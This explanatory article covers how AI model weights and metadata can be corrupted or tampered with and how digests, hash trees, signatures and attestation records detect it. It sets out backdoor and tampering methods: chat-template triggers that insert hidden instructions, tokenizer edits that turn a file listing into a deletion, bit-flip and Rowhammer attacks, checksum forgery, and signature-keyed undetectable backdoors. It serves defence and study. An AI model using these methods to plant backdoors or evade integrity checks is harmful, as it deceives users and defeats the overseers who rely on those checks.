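# Detecting tampering with AI model weights and metadata through identifiers and attestation records

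## What makes up a model and how it can be altered

Once training ends, an AI language model is a set of computer files. Most of the data in them is *weights*, the learned numbers the model uses to calculate its output. The rest is *metadata*, which describes the weights or governs their use. A faulty disk or a person with access can change these files, and the altered copy will often load without an error and answer most questions as before.

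The usual way to detect such changes is to compute a short identifier from a trusted copy, store it safely, and later compare it with one computed the same way from the copy in question. If the two identifiers differ, the files differ. Software distributors have protected programs this way for decades. The method is harder to apply to models because they run to tens or hundreds of gigabytes and because the people who distribute them routinely convert and repackage them for legitimate reasons.

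### The files

Google's *gemma-4-31B-it* is a language model on Hugging Face, the best-known *model hub* (a website where developers publish models for others to download). The whole repository comes to 62.6 GB. Apart from a few items that matter only to the hub, it contains the following:

| File | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Two `.safetensors` files | 49.8 GB and 12.8 GB | The weights |
| `model.safetensors.index.json` | 120 kB | A list of which weights are in which file |
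| `config.json` | 4.62 kB | The model's architecture |
| `generation_config.json` | 208 bytes | Default settings for producing text |
| `tokenizer.json` | 32.2 MB | The table that turns text into numbers and back |
| `tokenizer_config.json` | 3.08 kB | Settings for the tokenizer |
| `chat_template.jinja` | 18.7 kB | A program that lays out conversations |
| `processor_config.json` | 1.69 kB | Settings for preparing inputs such as images |
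| `README.md` | 28 kB | The model card |

Everything except the weights makes up about 0.05% of the download, but changing it can alter the model's behaviour as much as changing the weights can.

The weights are stored as *tensors*, which are named arrays of numbers. The software that saves a model splits large sets of tensors into *shards*, which are separate files of manageable size. Hugging Face's *Loading models*, part of the manual for its Transformers library, gives the default threshold as 50 GB, but developers can choose a lower one. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b*, for example, comes in fifteen shards of 4 to 5 GB each.

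Both models use Hugging Face's *safetensors* file format. The first eight bytes give the length of a header, the header lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and the raw numbers follow. The format forbids gaps and duplicate names, but the software does not check the values, so a file full of wrong numbers is still valid. A file also remains valid if somebody swaps the names of two tensors of the same shape, which leaves every number intact but puts some of them in the wrong place in the model.

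How much a changed weight matters depends partly on which of its bits changed. A computer stores such a number as a sign, an exponent that fixes its scale, and a fraction. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) works through the 32-bit case: flipping the sign bit of 1.5 gives −1.5, while flipping the lowest bit of the fraction moves it by about a ten-millionth. The highest exponent bit is another matter, and flipping it turns 0.75 into roughly 2.6 × 10³⁸. (The paper gives 3.1 × 10³⁸ as the result for 1.5. Under the usual standard for storing numbers, 1.5 in fact becomes the pattern reserved for "not a number".)

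One flip of that sort can ruin a model. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025), one well-chosen exponent flip near the start of the network reduced each of three reasoning models to 0% accuracy, and one random exponent flip reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B to 6%. Random errors usually do less damage because large models have a lot of redundancy. However, *Rotated Robustness* (2026) tested random flips at a rate of three bits in ten thousand in OPT-125M, a small older model, and the worst trial wrecked its predictions. The paper also found individual bits that could cause such a collapse alone.

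The configuration is a short text file that specifies settings such as the number of layers, the vocabulary size and the number type in which the software loads the weights. Changing the number type to a less precise one makes the software round the weights as it loads them, but leaves the shards on disk unchanged. Many configuration files also specify where to fetch the model from. *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (2025) warns that an attacker can point this entry to a different repository, leaving the original weights intact but unused.

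A language model works on numbers, so its tokenizer splits the user's text into fragments called *tokens*, looks up a number for each, and later turns the model's output numbers back into text. The chipmaker NVIDIA gives an example in which the model correctly arrives at "deny" but an edited tokenizer prints "allow". The tokenizer is stored in a plain text file, which is far easier to edit than the weights. In *Tokenizer Tampering*, Divyanshu (2026) changed one string in this file, which turned a model's harmless command to list files into a command that deletes one. Fine-tuning, meaning further training for a particular purpose, does not repair such an edit because it does not change the vocabulary.

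Some edits have much less effect. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) describes deliberately damaging a tokenizer's merge list, the rules for joining small text fragments into larger ones. The results suggest that a model relies mainly on a core of well-trained tokens, and that only very aggressive damage destroys this core.

The *chat template* is a small program that adds special markers to a conversation to show who is speaking. The chat model receives the conversation and its markers as one long sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two models that were built on the same base but expect quite different markers, and warns that either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. The template runs every time somebody uses the model, and any text it adds becomes part of the model's input.

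The *model card* is mostly for people to read. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, it should cover the model's intended uses, limitations, training data and evaluation results, and it can also state the licence and the base model. Changing the card usually doesn't affect the model's computation, but it can still do harm, since someone may act on a false claim that the model passed an evaluation or that its licence permits commercial use. The hub does use one entry, the tag for the model's task, to determine which interface to offer for the model.

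### Corruption and tampering

*Corruption* is an accidental change to weights or metadata. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, checks what it downloads. *Ollama Downloader in Rust (ODIR)*, the page of an alternative download tool, quotes an error that some users see: "digest mismatch, file must be downloaded again". This means the downloaded bytes differ from the ones Ollama expected, most likely because the transfer went wrong.

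*Tampering* is a deliberate, unauthorised change. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker could tamper with a model by adding fewer than ten lines to its chat template, without changing its weights. When the user's message contained a chosen phrase, the template inserted a hidden instruction ahead of everything else. Across eighteen models, this reduced factual accuracy from 90% to 15% on average. The researchers measured no loss when the phrase was absent.

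Gross damage is easier to notice. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a copy of a 27-billion-parameter model in which the experimenters had damaged one weight matrix. The copy failed every problem in its initial test and produced loops and broken text. It then located the fault because the largest weight in the damaged matrix was 1,397 times the typical one, against at most 162 times in the other matrices it compared. An attacker who wants to stay hidden will avoid such conspicuous changes.

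Altered bytes do not show whether a change was accidental or deliberate. Trend Micro's *When Tokenizers Drift* describes tokenizer changes that make the same text take up two or three times as many tokens, which raises bills, and the cause may be a careless edit or an attack. An identifier detects both but cannot distinguish between them. The distinction matters when deciding where to keep the identifier. A person who can replace a model file can often replace an identifier published beside it too, so an identifier in the same folder protects well against corruption, such as a disk error, but poorly against tampering.

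Many changes to a released model are routine maintenance. Gemma's maintainers have repaired its chat template and added an entry to its tokenizer settings since release, but its weight shards have stayed the same. The maintainers of gpt-oss-120b likewise edited its chat template and generation settings without changing the weights. In each case, a fresh download would not match an old identifier, even though nobody had tampered with the model.

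### From training to memory

The weights can first be altered when the developer's software writes the finished model to disk. If an intruder or a bug changes them before anyone computes an identifier, the copy treated as trusted is already wrong. Google acknowledged this risk in April 2025 when it announced a library for signing models, developed with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. The library's guarantee to users depends on the assumption that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

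The model goes from the developer's storage to a hub, and often to several owners in turn. Google describes one team training a large model, a second fine-tuning it and a third building it into an application, with a hub connecting them. Someone who takes over a publisher's account can replace the files on the hub. The hub itself can also suffer a breach, as Hugging Face did in July 2026.

Many users never download the developer's own files. Developers typically release weights at full precision, and volunteers then produce *quantized* versions, which store each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on smaller machines. In April 2026, Fogel and Cohen's team counted more than 1.8 million files on Hugging Face in GGUF, a popular format for such versions that packs weights, tokenizer and template into a single file. Users tend to take a high download count as a sign of safety. Other users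 add an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, to the original model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that a malicious adapter can change behaviour while the base weights stay the same, and that some repositories contain code that runs as the model loads.

After the download, the files sit on the user's disk, where accidents or intruders can alter them. To load them, the software builds an empty model from the configuration, reads the tensors from the shards, converts them if necessary and spreads them over the available processors. There are now two copies, and a check of the files on disk does not cover the one in memory. Attackers can change that copy without physical access to the machine. In the Rowhammer technique, a program repeatedly reads certain rows of memory until bits flip in neighbouring rows. Wang, Larson and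 colleagues (2026) observe in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* that an attacker can search a public copy of a model for vulnerable bits and later flip the same bits in a running copy. They found that one flip can be enough to make a model tend towards the same output whatever the input.

There is also software around the model that was not part of the download. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) highlights wrappers, the code a company uses to assemble prompts and process the answers, and the settings files that this code reads. Altering a wrapper and its settings files together can change what users see without changing any file the developer released.

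Google advises checking a model before every use: when it is uploaded to a hub, when it is selected for an application, and before any further training. A single check at download would miss later changes.

### Digests, signatures and attestations

The identifier is nearly always a *digest*, the output of a *cryptographic hash function*, which takes a file of any size and returns a short string of fixed length. The same bytes always give the same digest, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to make a second file with the same digest as a given file under SHA-256, the function in common use. Hugging Face's *gemma-3-4b-pt-4bit / model.safetensors* page lists a 64-character digest, beginning 67b9daf2, for 3.4 GB of weights.

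Because a model has many files, its publisher can create a *manifest*, which lists the files with a digest for each. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from C2PA, an industry body that sets standards for tracing the origin of digital content, allows one top-level manifest to cover all the files. A *root digest*, computed from the files' digests, can then represent the whole model.

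A *digital signature* protects the manifest. The signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly these bytes. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes signing the manifest and storing the signature in a separate file next to the model. An intruder can still overwrite both the model and the signature, but cannot produce a new signature that passes a check against the original public key.

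An *attestation* is a signed statement by a named party about a model or a machine, for example that a certain developer released the model with a certain root digest. The signature proves who made the statement but not that the statement is true. So in the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), users first decide whether they trust the signer, then check the signature, and only then rely on the claim. If the claim turns out to be false, they can trust that signer less in future.

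An *attestation authority* stores such statements and compares the identifiers people present with those it holds. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes this kind of arrangement for public agencies that use a language model to assess funding applications. The agency signs and publishes the approved digests of the model, prompt template, scoring rubric and software. An independent verifier, perhaps an audit office, then compares these digests with a signed report from the machine that runs the assessment.

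In outline, the check takes four steps:

1. The developer, or somebody else with access to a trusted copy, computes its identifiers.
2. The authority stores them in a signed entry, the *attestation record*.
3. Whoever holds a copy later computes its identifiers afresh by the same method.
4. The authority compares the new identifiers with the stored ones and reports a match or a mismatch.

Comparing a model's identifier with the one on record takes a fraction of a second. Interpreting the result is harder for the *relying party*, the person or organisation deciding whether to use the model. A match indicates that the copy is the same as the recorded one, but the recorded copy may have had a hidden flaw from the start, and the version in memory may have changed since the check. A mismatch may mean sabotage, a failed download or a repaired chat template.

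## How identifiers are computed and what the mathematics guarantees

The simplest identifier is the digest of one whole file. SHA-256 adds padding and the file's length to the end of the file, then splits the result into 64-byte pieces. It mixes each piece in order into a 256-bit state, using 64 rounds of additions, shifts and logical operations. The state after the last piece is the digest. The larger of Gemma's two shards, at 49.8 GB, has about 778 million pieces. Changing one bit anywhere in the file changes about half of the digest's 256 bits.

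Short texts behave the same way. The digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, but adding an invisible line break after the word changes the beginning to 5891b5b5. The digest of an empty file begins e3b0c442, which is worth recognizing because it turns up when a download fails before the first byte arrives.

### Checksums and cryptographic hashes

Storage and network software often relies on a shorter value called a *checksum*. CRC-32, a common checksum, has 32 bits, so it has 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible values. If an error scrambles a file at random, the checksum stays the same about once in 4.3 billion cases. That is good enough for catching accidental errors, since a storage operator who had a million of them a day would miss one about every twelve years.

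CRC-32 is useless against an attacker because it is linear. Flipping a particular bit in a file always changes the same bits of the checksum, whatever the rest of the file contains. An attacker can make any change to the weights, see how the checksum changed, and solve a small set of equations to find a few dozen other bits to flip that restore the original checksum. These can be the lowest bits of a few dozen weights, which hardly affect the model.

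Nobody has found a shortcut of this kind in SHA-256. Different files with the same digest exist because there are more possible files than digests, but an attacker has to find them. How hard that is depends on which files the attacker controls.

An intruder who wants to replace a model on a hub undetected needs a second file with the same digest as the one on record, which cryptographers call a *second preimage*. If there is no better method than trying files one by one, each try succeeds with a probability of 1 in 2²⁵⁶, so the search takes about 2²⁵⁶ tries, or roughly 10⁷⁷.

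A dishonest supplier has an easier task, because the supplier makes both files. The supplier needs a *collision*, which is any two models with the same digest, where one is harmless and the other harmful. The supplier then submits the harmless model for approval and delivers the harmful one. Among *q* files there are about *q*²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with a probability of 1 in 2²⁵⁶, so the expected number of matches is *q*²/2²⁵⁷. This reaches one half when *q* is 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that computed a billion billion digests per second would need about eleven trillion years to compute that many.

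The estimate of the intruder's work is too high for very large files. In *Second Preimages on n-Bit Hash Functions for Much Less than 2ⁿ Work* (2005), Kelsey and Schneier showed that an intruder can try to match any of the intermediate states the hash function passes through while processing the file. A 140 GB file has about 2³¹ of these states, which reduces the work to around 2²²⁵, still far out of reach.

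These numbers assume an ideal function whose outputs look random. Nobody has proved that SHA-256 is one, but people trust it because attempts to break it have failed for more than twenty years. Finding a collision in its predecessor, SHA-1, which has 160-bit digests, should have taken about 2⁸⁰ tries, but Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues made two different PDF files with the same digest after about 2⁶³ (*The First Collision for Full SHA-1*, 2017). Nobody has published a practical way to find a second preimage for SHA-1. An authority that still used it would therefore be exposed to dishonest suppliers but probably not yet to intruders.

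People can also lose the protection of a good hash function by comparing only the first eight characters of two digests. Eight hexadecimal characters hold 32 bits, so an attacker needs only about 4.3 billion tries to match them. Each try takes little compute, because the attacker can vary the last few bytes of the file and reuse the hash state from everything before them.

### One digest per tensor

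Re-saving Gemma's two shards as ten, or adding a comment to a header, changes the digest of every affected file but none of the weights. A file digest also doesn't show where in the 49.8 GB a change occurred. Computing one digest for each tensor solves both problems, because the digests don't depend on how the software packed the tensors into files, and a changed digest identifies the tensor that changed. The digests for ten thousand tensors take up only 320 kB.

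A tensor digest has to cover the tensor's name, number type and shape as well as its bytes. Leaving any of them out lets some change go unnoticed:

| Left out | Change that goes unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Name | Somebody swaps two tensors of the same shape. The collection of digests stays the same, but both tensors are now in the wrong place in the model. |
| Number type | Somebody relabels 16-bit numbers as a different 16-bit type. The bits that stand for 1.0 in the float16 type stand for about 0.0078 in bfloat16. |
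| Shape | Somebody relabels two rows of three numbers as three rows of two. The rows 1 2 3 and 4 5 6 become 1 2, 3 4 and 5 6. |
| Bytes | Somebody replaces the weights themselves. |

It is safer to include the shape in the digest. Loading software would reject many wrong shapes because the configuration implies the right ones, but an attacker who can edit the weight files can often edit the configuration too.

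The software must also mark where each field ends. If it joins the name and the shape without a marker, the encodings of a tensor "w1" of length 28 and a tensor "w12" of length 8 both start with "w128". Writing each field's length before the field removes the ambiguity.

A tensor digest is stricter than a comparison of numerical values. Zero and negative zero, for example, behave alike in nearly all calculations but have different bits. A conversion tool that turns one into the other will therefore cause a mismatch even though the model works as before.

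For extremely large models, the Coalition for Secure AI suggests computing digests for portions of a file, so that several processors can share the work. If the portions have a fixed size and the header grows by a few bytes, all the data after it shifts and every later portion gets a new digest. Computing a digest for each tensor avoids this problem.

### Metadata and canonical form

Metadata is mostly text, and the same information can be written in many ways. One program writes one millionth as `1e-06` and another as `0.000001`. Some programs sort the settings in a configuration file by name, while others keep the developer's original order. Windows and Linux traditionally use different characters to end a line. If the developer's tool and the authority's tool write the same configuration differently, the digests will not match and the check will raise a false alarm.

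To prevent this, both tools first put the file into a *canonical form*, a single agreed way to write any given content. Most configuration files are in JSON. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a 2020 specification, sorts the settings in such a file by name, drops optional spaces and allows only one way to write each number. Two tools that read the same settings then produce the same bytes, and so the same digest.

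Weights also need an agreed form, though a simpler one. Every tool must use the same field order in a tensor digest, the same notation for the number type and the same byte order for each number.

Canonicalization that goes too far can hide a real change. Reordering the settings in a configuration file or adding spaces between them has no effect, but extra spaces in a chat template can become part of the model's input, and reordering a tokenizer's merge list changes which fragments the tokenizer joins first. A tool should therefore ignore only the differences that the software loading the model also ignores, and hash everything else unchanged.

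If a configuration file gives the same setting twice with different values, some programs use the first value and others the last. An attacker could exploit this by adding a harmful value that the checking tool discards but the loading software uses. The safest rule is to reject any file with duplicate settings.

An authority can store both the exact digest of a metadata file and the digest of its canonical form. If only the exact digest differs, only the formatting has changed. Separate digests for the configuration, tokenizer, chat template and model card also help, because maintainers often correct model cards, and a spelling correction should not look the same as an edited tokenizer.

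### The manifest and the root digest

A correct digest for every file does not show that the files belong together. Suppose a publisher signs each file separately and later repairs a faulty chat template. An attacker could combine the old template with the current weights, and every signature would still be valid. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that signing the parts of a model separately can let them become mismatched, and recommends one signed manifest for the whole model.

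To compute the root digest, the software puts the manifest into canonical form, with the file paths in a fixed order, and hashes the result. For Gemma, the 32-byte digest represents 62.6 GB of files. Other documents, such as a test report or a contract, can cite this digest to specify exactly which model they are about.

According to the Coalition, a small model may need only one digest for all its files, but larger models should have one per file. Several processors can then compute the digests at the same time. A user can also check just the files they need, which avoids reading a lot of data when a publisher offers the same weights in several formats.

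The checker recomputes each digest from the files on disk and compares it with the manifest. If it checks only the files listed in the manifest, it will miss a Python script that somebody has added to the folder, and some software runs such scripts while loading a model. The checker must therefore also look for files in the folder that the manifest doesn't list. The Coalition suggests that hubs could reject uploads containing such files.

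### Hash trees

With one digest per file, checking any part of a 50 GB shard means reading all of it. With a *hash tree*, also known as a Merkle tree, software can check a small part alone. To build the tree, the software cuts the data into blocks and computes a digest for each block. It then groups these digests, computes a digest for each group, and repeats this until only one digest, the root, is left.

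Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models in secure hardware, gives the example of 140 GB of weights split into blocks of 4 KB (4,096 bytes), which makes about 34 million blocks. A binary tree, which joins digests in pairs, needs 26 levels to cover them, because 25 levels cover only 2²⁵, or about 33.6 million. Tinfoil's software, Modelwrap, instead puts 128 digests in each group, because 128 digests of 32 bytes exactly fill a 4 KB block. Its tree needs only four levels, since three cover 2.1 million blocks and four cover 268 million.

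| | Binary tree | 128 branches per node |
|---|---|---|
| Block digests | 34.2 million | 34.2 million |
| Levels above the block digests | 26 | 4 |
| Storage for the whole tree | 2.2 GB (1.6%) | 1.1 GB (0.8%) |
| Other digests needed to check one block | 26 (832 bytes) | Up to 508 (16 kB) |

The binary tree is better for sending a short proof over a network. The wider tree takes half the space and needs fewer reads from disk, which suits a computer that checks each block as it loads a model. Tinfoil's own benchmarks also showed about 0.8% extra storage, whatever the size of the model.

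Suppose that one bit flips 100 GB into the weights. With 128 branches per node, the change moves up the tree as follows (counting from zero):

1. The flipped bit is in block 24,414,062, so that block's digest changes.
2. The block's digest is one of the 128 in node 190,734 on the first level. The node's contents have changed, so its own digest changes too.
3. That digest is part of node 1,490 on the second level, which therefore also gets a new digest.
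4. The same happens to node 11 on the third level.
5. The digest of node 11 is part of the single node at the top, whose digest is the root.

The flip changed five of about 34.4 million digests, including the root. An engineer who has the original tree can find the damaged block by hashing the faulty copy once, comparing the top nodes of the two trees, and following the digest that differs at each level. The search passes through four nodes and takes at most 512 comparisons.

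A matching root guarantees that all the blocks match, unless somebody has found a collision. If two sets of data have the same size and the same root, we can compare their trees from the top down. If the top nodes differ, two different inputs have the same digest, which is a collision. If the top nodes are the same, they contain the same digests, and the same reasoning applies to the level below. Continuing down to the blocks either reveals a collision or shows that every block is equal. Forging data to fit a given root is therefore at least as hard as finding a collision in the hash function.

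The argument holds only if both trees have the same number of levels. Otherwise an attacker could present the contents of a node, which are a row of digests, as a block of data. Designers prevent this by fixing the length of the data along with the root, or by prepending one marker byte to every block and a different one to every node before hashing.

### What a mismatch reveals

A single root digest can only match or fail to match. An authority that also keeps digests for the files, tensors and metadata can compare them all, and the pattern of mismatches narrows down what happened:

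| What differs from the record | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| File digests, but no tensor digests | Somebody re-saved the weights or divided them into different shards. |
| One tensor | Somebody edited that tensor, or a storage error damaged it. |
| A regular group of tensors, such as one matrix in every layer | Somebody trained only those tensors further, or merged an adapter into them. |
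| Every tensor | Somebody converted the model to another number type, trained all of it further or substituted a different model. |
| Only metadata | Somebody changed the configuration, tokenizer, chat template or model card. |
| Only the root | Somebody added, removed or renamed a file. |

The last case can also arise if the two sides build the manifest differently, for example by sorting the paths in different orders, so it makes sense to rule that out first.

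A hash tree can narrow the search further. A tensor with 100 million 16-bit weights takes up 200 MB, or about 49,000 blocks. A change in only one block may come from a flipped bit or a small edit, but if every block has changed, somebody has probably retrained or replaced the tensor.

If every tensor mismatches, the number types can help explain why. A copy that lists 8-bit numbers where the record has 16-bit ones is probably a quantized version. If the names, types and shapes match and only the bytes differ, further training or a substitution is more likely.

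These are only likely explanations, and an attacker can imitate the harmless ones. Someone who alters a model and then quantizes it produces the same pattern as a volunteer who only quantizes it. Digests cannot distinguish the two cases, so the checker must repeat the conversion from the original or use an identifier that survives conversion.

A digest cannot distinguish accidental changes from tampering, because flipping a given bit produces the same digest whether a cosmic ray or an intruder flipped it. It also does not show how large the change was, since about half of the digest's bits differ whether one weight has changed or all of them.

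Evidence about what changed a file has to come from sources other than its digest. A disk's error log may show a failed read where the file is stored, or an access log may show who last wrote to it. If a good copy is available, an engineer can compare the bytes. A block full of zeros suggests a failed write, while one changed web address in a configuration file suggests that a person changed it. The digest can't be used to repair the file either, because nobody can reconstruct the original from it.

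### Sameness and safety

A matching digest proves that a file is identical to the recorded copy but not that it is safe, because an identical copy has any flaws the recorded one had. The Coalition for Secure AI similarly notes that signatures do not by themselves guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

Knowing that copies are identical still helps in judging safety, because one test can cover all of them. If a laboratory publishes test results for a model along with its root digest, anyone whose copy has the same digest knows that the results apply to their files. They need to trust the laboratory's tests, but don't have to repeat them.

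*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can plant a *backdoor* (a hidden way to control the model's output) that no efficient test will find. The proofs are about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. A bank's program for approving or refusing loans is one example.

One backdoor construction uses digital signatures. The trainer generates a secret key and a public key, then adds a hidden component to an honest classifier. This component reads part of each input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid under the public key, the component changes the classifier's answer. Otherwise it does nothing. With the secret key, the trainer can slightly alter almost any input so that it contains a valid signature, for example to get a rejected loan application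 approved.

A tester without the secret key would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor, so the honest and backdoored classifiers give the same answer on every input the tester can realistically find. More exactly, any testing program that runs in a reasonable time, whatever inputs it chooses, is almost equally likely to raise an alarm for either classifier. As the key gets longer, the difference in probability shrinks faster than the inverse of any fixed power of the key's length. Even someone who has seen some of the trainer's altered inputs cannot produce new ones.

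This result covers testers who can only use the classifier. Someone who can read its weights might notice the component that checks signatures. For testers with that access, Goldwasser and colleagues proved a narrower result about certain simple models in which some of the weights are random numbers. A dishonest trainer draws these numbers from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret direction, and moving an input along this direction changes the model's answer. Under a standard assumption about hard mathematical problems, no efficient test can distinguish these weights from honestly generated ones, even with full access to the weights and training data.

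The theorem does not imply that every backdoor is undetectable. For example, anyone who reads a chat template can see an instruction that an attacker has added to it. The stronger result, about testers who can read the weights, applies to models much simpler than today's language models. Still, it rules out any general method for certifying that an arbitrary model is free of backdoors.

Digests can help against some of these backdoors, because the theorem assumes the tester has only the suspicious model. If an honest developer released the model and an attacker planted the backdoor later, comparing the model's digest with the original reveals the change in the weights, however well the backdoor is hidden. If the developer planted it, there is no honest original to compare with, so the relying party has to decide whether to trust the developer and the training process.

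### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Digests depend on a hash function, and the signatures that protect them also depend on a *public-key algorithm*. This algorithm must make it practically impossible to work out the secret key from the public one. In December 2026, doubts arose about some of these algorithms.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They see no immediate threat to the public but recommend a faster move to *post-quantum* algorithms, which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers. The weaknesses do not affect these algorithms.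 NIST, the US standards institute that selected them, has reviewed recent results from Anthropic and remains confident in its choice (NIST, 2026).

Three days before the companies' statement, the NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, which also protects government systems, told operators of national security systems to speed up the move to post-quantum algorithms immediately. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes a more reassuring statement by the NSA and two other federal bodies, which saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

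In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) tries to use the NSA's list of algorithms that operators should look for in their systems to work out which algorithms are weak. The list includes most *elliptic curves*, a widely used basis for public-key algorithms, but exempts two of the larger ones. It leaves out RSA, an older algorithm whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Valsorda concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves such as P-256 and Ed25519, both common in digital signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. RSA and the larger curve P-384 might be adequate for now, and Valsorda sees no new problem with ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature standard.

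The computer scientist Steven Bellovin reads the advisory in much the same way in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). He takes the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI systems have made no progress on factoring. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed on the discovery and is more worried about RSA. Prince tells people to assume that the discovery concerns anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

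Neither the companies' statement nor Valsorda's analysis mentions hash functions. SHA-256 doesn't use elliptic curves or factoring, so a break in either would not by itself make collisions easier to find. NIST's existing transition plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), likewise describes replacing other algorithms, those used for digital signatures and for agreeing on secret keys.

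AI has made some progress against cryptography that does not use public keys. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of this type, and a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. Neither result affected any system in use. The results justify continuing to watch SHA-256 but not yet replacing it.

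If Valsorda is right, signed records are more exposed than the digests in them. Anyone who could work out an authority's secret Ed25519 key could sign a false record with the digests of a tampered model, and that model would pass the check. The authority could guard against this by signing its existing digests again with ML-DSA, without recomputing them from the models.

Adding new signatures is not enough, because authentication becomes secure only when no vulnerable key remains trusted, as Valsorda points out. Anyone who checks signatures would also have to stop accepting the old key. After that, an old signature would be good evidence only if something else, such as a dated copy held by another party, showed that the record existed before anyone could forge it.

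## How an attestation authority records and checks a model

An attestation authority needs the correct identifiers for the original model and truthfully reported ones for the copy it is checking. It also has to give its answer in a form that nobody can forge or reuse. Standards bodies, companies and researchers have published designs that describe what such a system should do, but only Atlas, a design from Intel, comes with measurements of how well it works, and those are preliminary.

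### Roles

The usual names for the parties come from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets the internet's technical standards. The document, also known as RFC 9334, is informational and not itself an internet standard. It describes roles and messages but no particular protocol. Its authors mainly had devices in mind, such as a laptop that must show its software is in good order before it can join a company's network, but the same roles fit a model:

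| Term in RFC 9334 | In a model check |
|---|---|
| Attester | The computer that holds the copy and computes its identifiers |
| Evidence | The signed identifiers that this computer sends |
| Reference value provider | The developer, or another party with a trusted copy |
| Reference values | The expected identifiers in the attestation record |
| Verifier | The attestation authority |
| Attestation result | The authority's signed answer |
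| Relying party | Whoever decides whether to use the model |

One party can have several roles. Someone who downloads a model and checks it on their own computer is both the attester and the relying party, and a developer who answers questions about its own models is both the reference value provider and the verifier.

The relying party must already have the authority's public key to distinguish the authority's answers from an impostor's. Birkholz and colleagues call this key a *trust anchor*. If an attacker can replace the trust anchor, all the later checks are worthless, so the relying party should get the key through a different channel from the model.

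The answer can reach the relying party in two ways. In the *passport model*, whoever holds the copy gets a signed answer from the authority and shows it to any number of relying parties. In the *background-check model*, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to the authority for checking.

A passport saves the authority work, but it can go out of date. A company could keep showing a "match" result after the developer has withdrawn the model, unless the result has an expiry date. A background check is up to date, but the authority must be online and learns which models its users are running.

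### Enrolling a model

Before the authority can check any copies, the developer has to enrol the original:

1. The developer computes the digests of the files and metadata, and ideally of each tensor too, and combines them into a manifest and a root digest.
2. The developer signs the manifest and sends it to the authority with any other claims about the model.
3. The authority checks the signature and confirms that this developer may register models under this name.
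4. If the authority has access to the files, it recomputes the digests itself.
5. The authority adds a date and a record number, signs the entry and stores it.

The developer should take the first two steps as early as possible. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a model at the end of training, because an insider could tamper with it between then and publication. It also considers a second signature at publication worthwhile.

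Without the third step, anyone could register a tampered copy under the name of a well-known model. The IETF standard *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, June 2026) requires a service that records signed statements to check every signature against a list of trusted issuers. The service must also publish its rules for accepting statements, so that outsiders can later repeat its checks.

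The fourth step is optional because a record needs only hashes. The 2026 standard lets an issuer sign the hash of something too large or too sensitive to send. The developer of a secret model can therefore enrol it without showing it to anyone, but the authority then knows only what the developer claimed.

### Checking a copy

Suppose a company wants to know whether the copy on its supplier's server is genuine. A check in which the authority contacts the server directly could go as follows:

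1. The company asks the authority about a named model and version, and includes a random number that it has just generated.
2. The authority sends the server a different random number.
3. The server recomputes the digests from its files and signs them together with the authority's number.
4. The authority checks the signature and the number, then compares the root digest with the one on record. If they differ, it compares the files one by one.
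5. The authority signs its answer together with the company's number.
6. The company checks the signature and the number, then decides whether to use the model.

The random numbers, which cryptographers call *nonces*, prevent *replay*, the reuse of an old message. An attacker who controls the network could save a signed "match" in March and send it again in June, after the developer has withdrawn the model, but the company would reject it because it contains the company's March number instead of the new one. A 128-bit random number will practically never repeat.

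Birkholz and colleagues also describe two alternatives. The first is a signed timestamp, which needs no exchange of numbers but requires the signer to have a trustworthy clock, and many secure areas of processors lack one. The second is for a central service to regularly send everyone a new shared number, so the authority doesn't have to remember a separate number for every request.

A nonce shows when the server signed its digests but not when it computed them. A server could compute them in January and sign the same values every day until somebody alters the model. A dishonest supplier could skip the computation and copy the correct digests from the public record.

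If the authority has its own copy of the model, it can ask the server to hash a random number followed by the whole model. The server then needs all the model's bytes to answer. The number has to come first because otherwise the server could save the hash function's state after processing the model, delete the files and still answer correctly. A correct answer shows only that the supplier has access to a matching copy, and the supplier may be running a different one.

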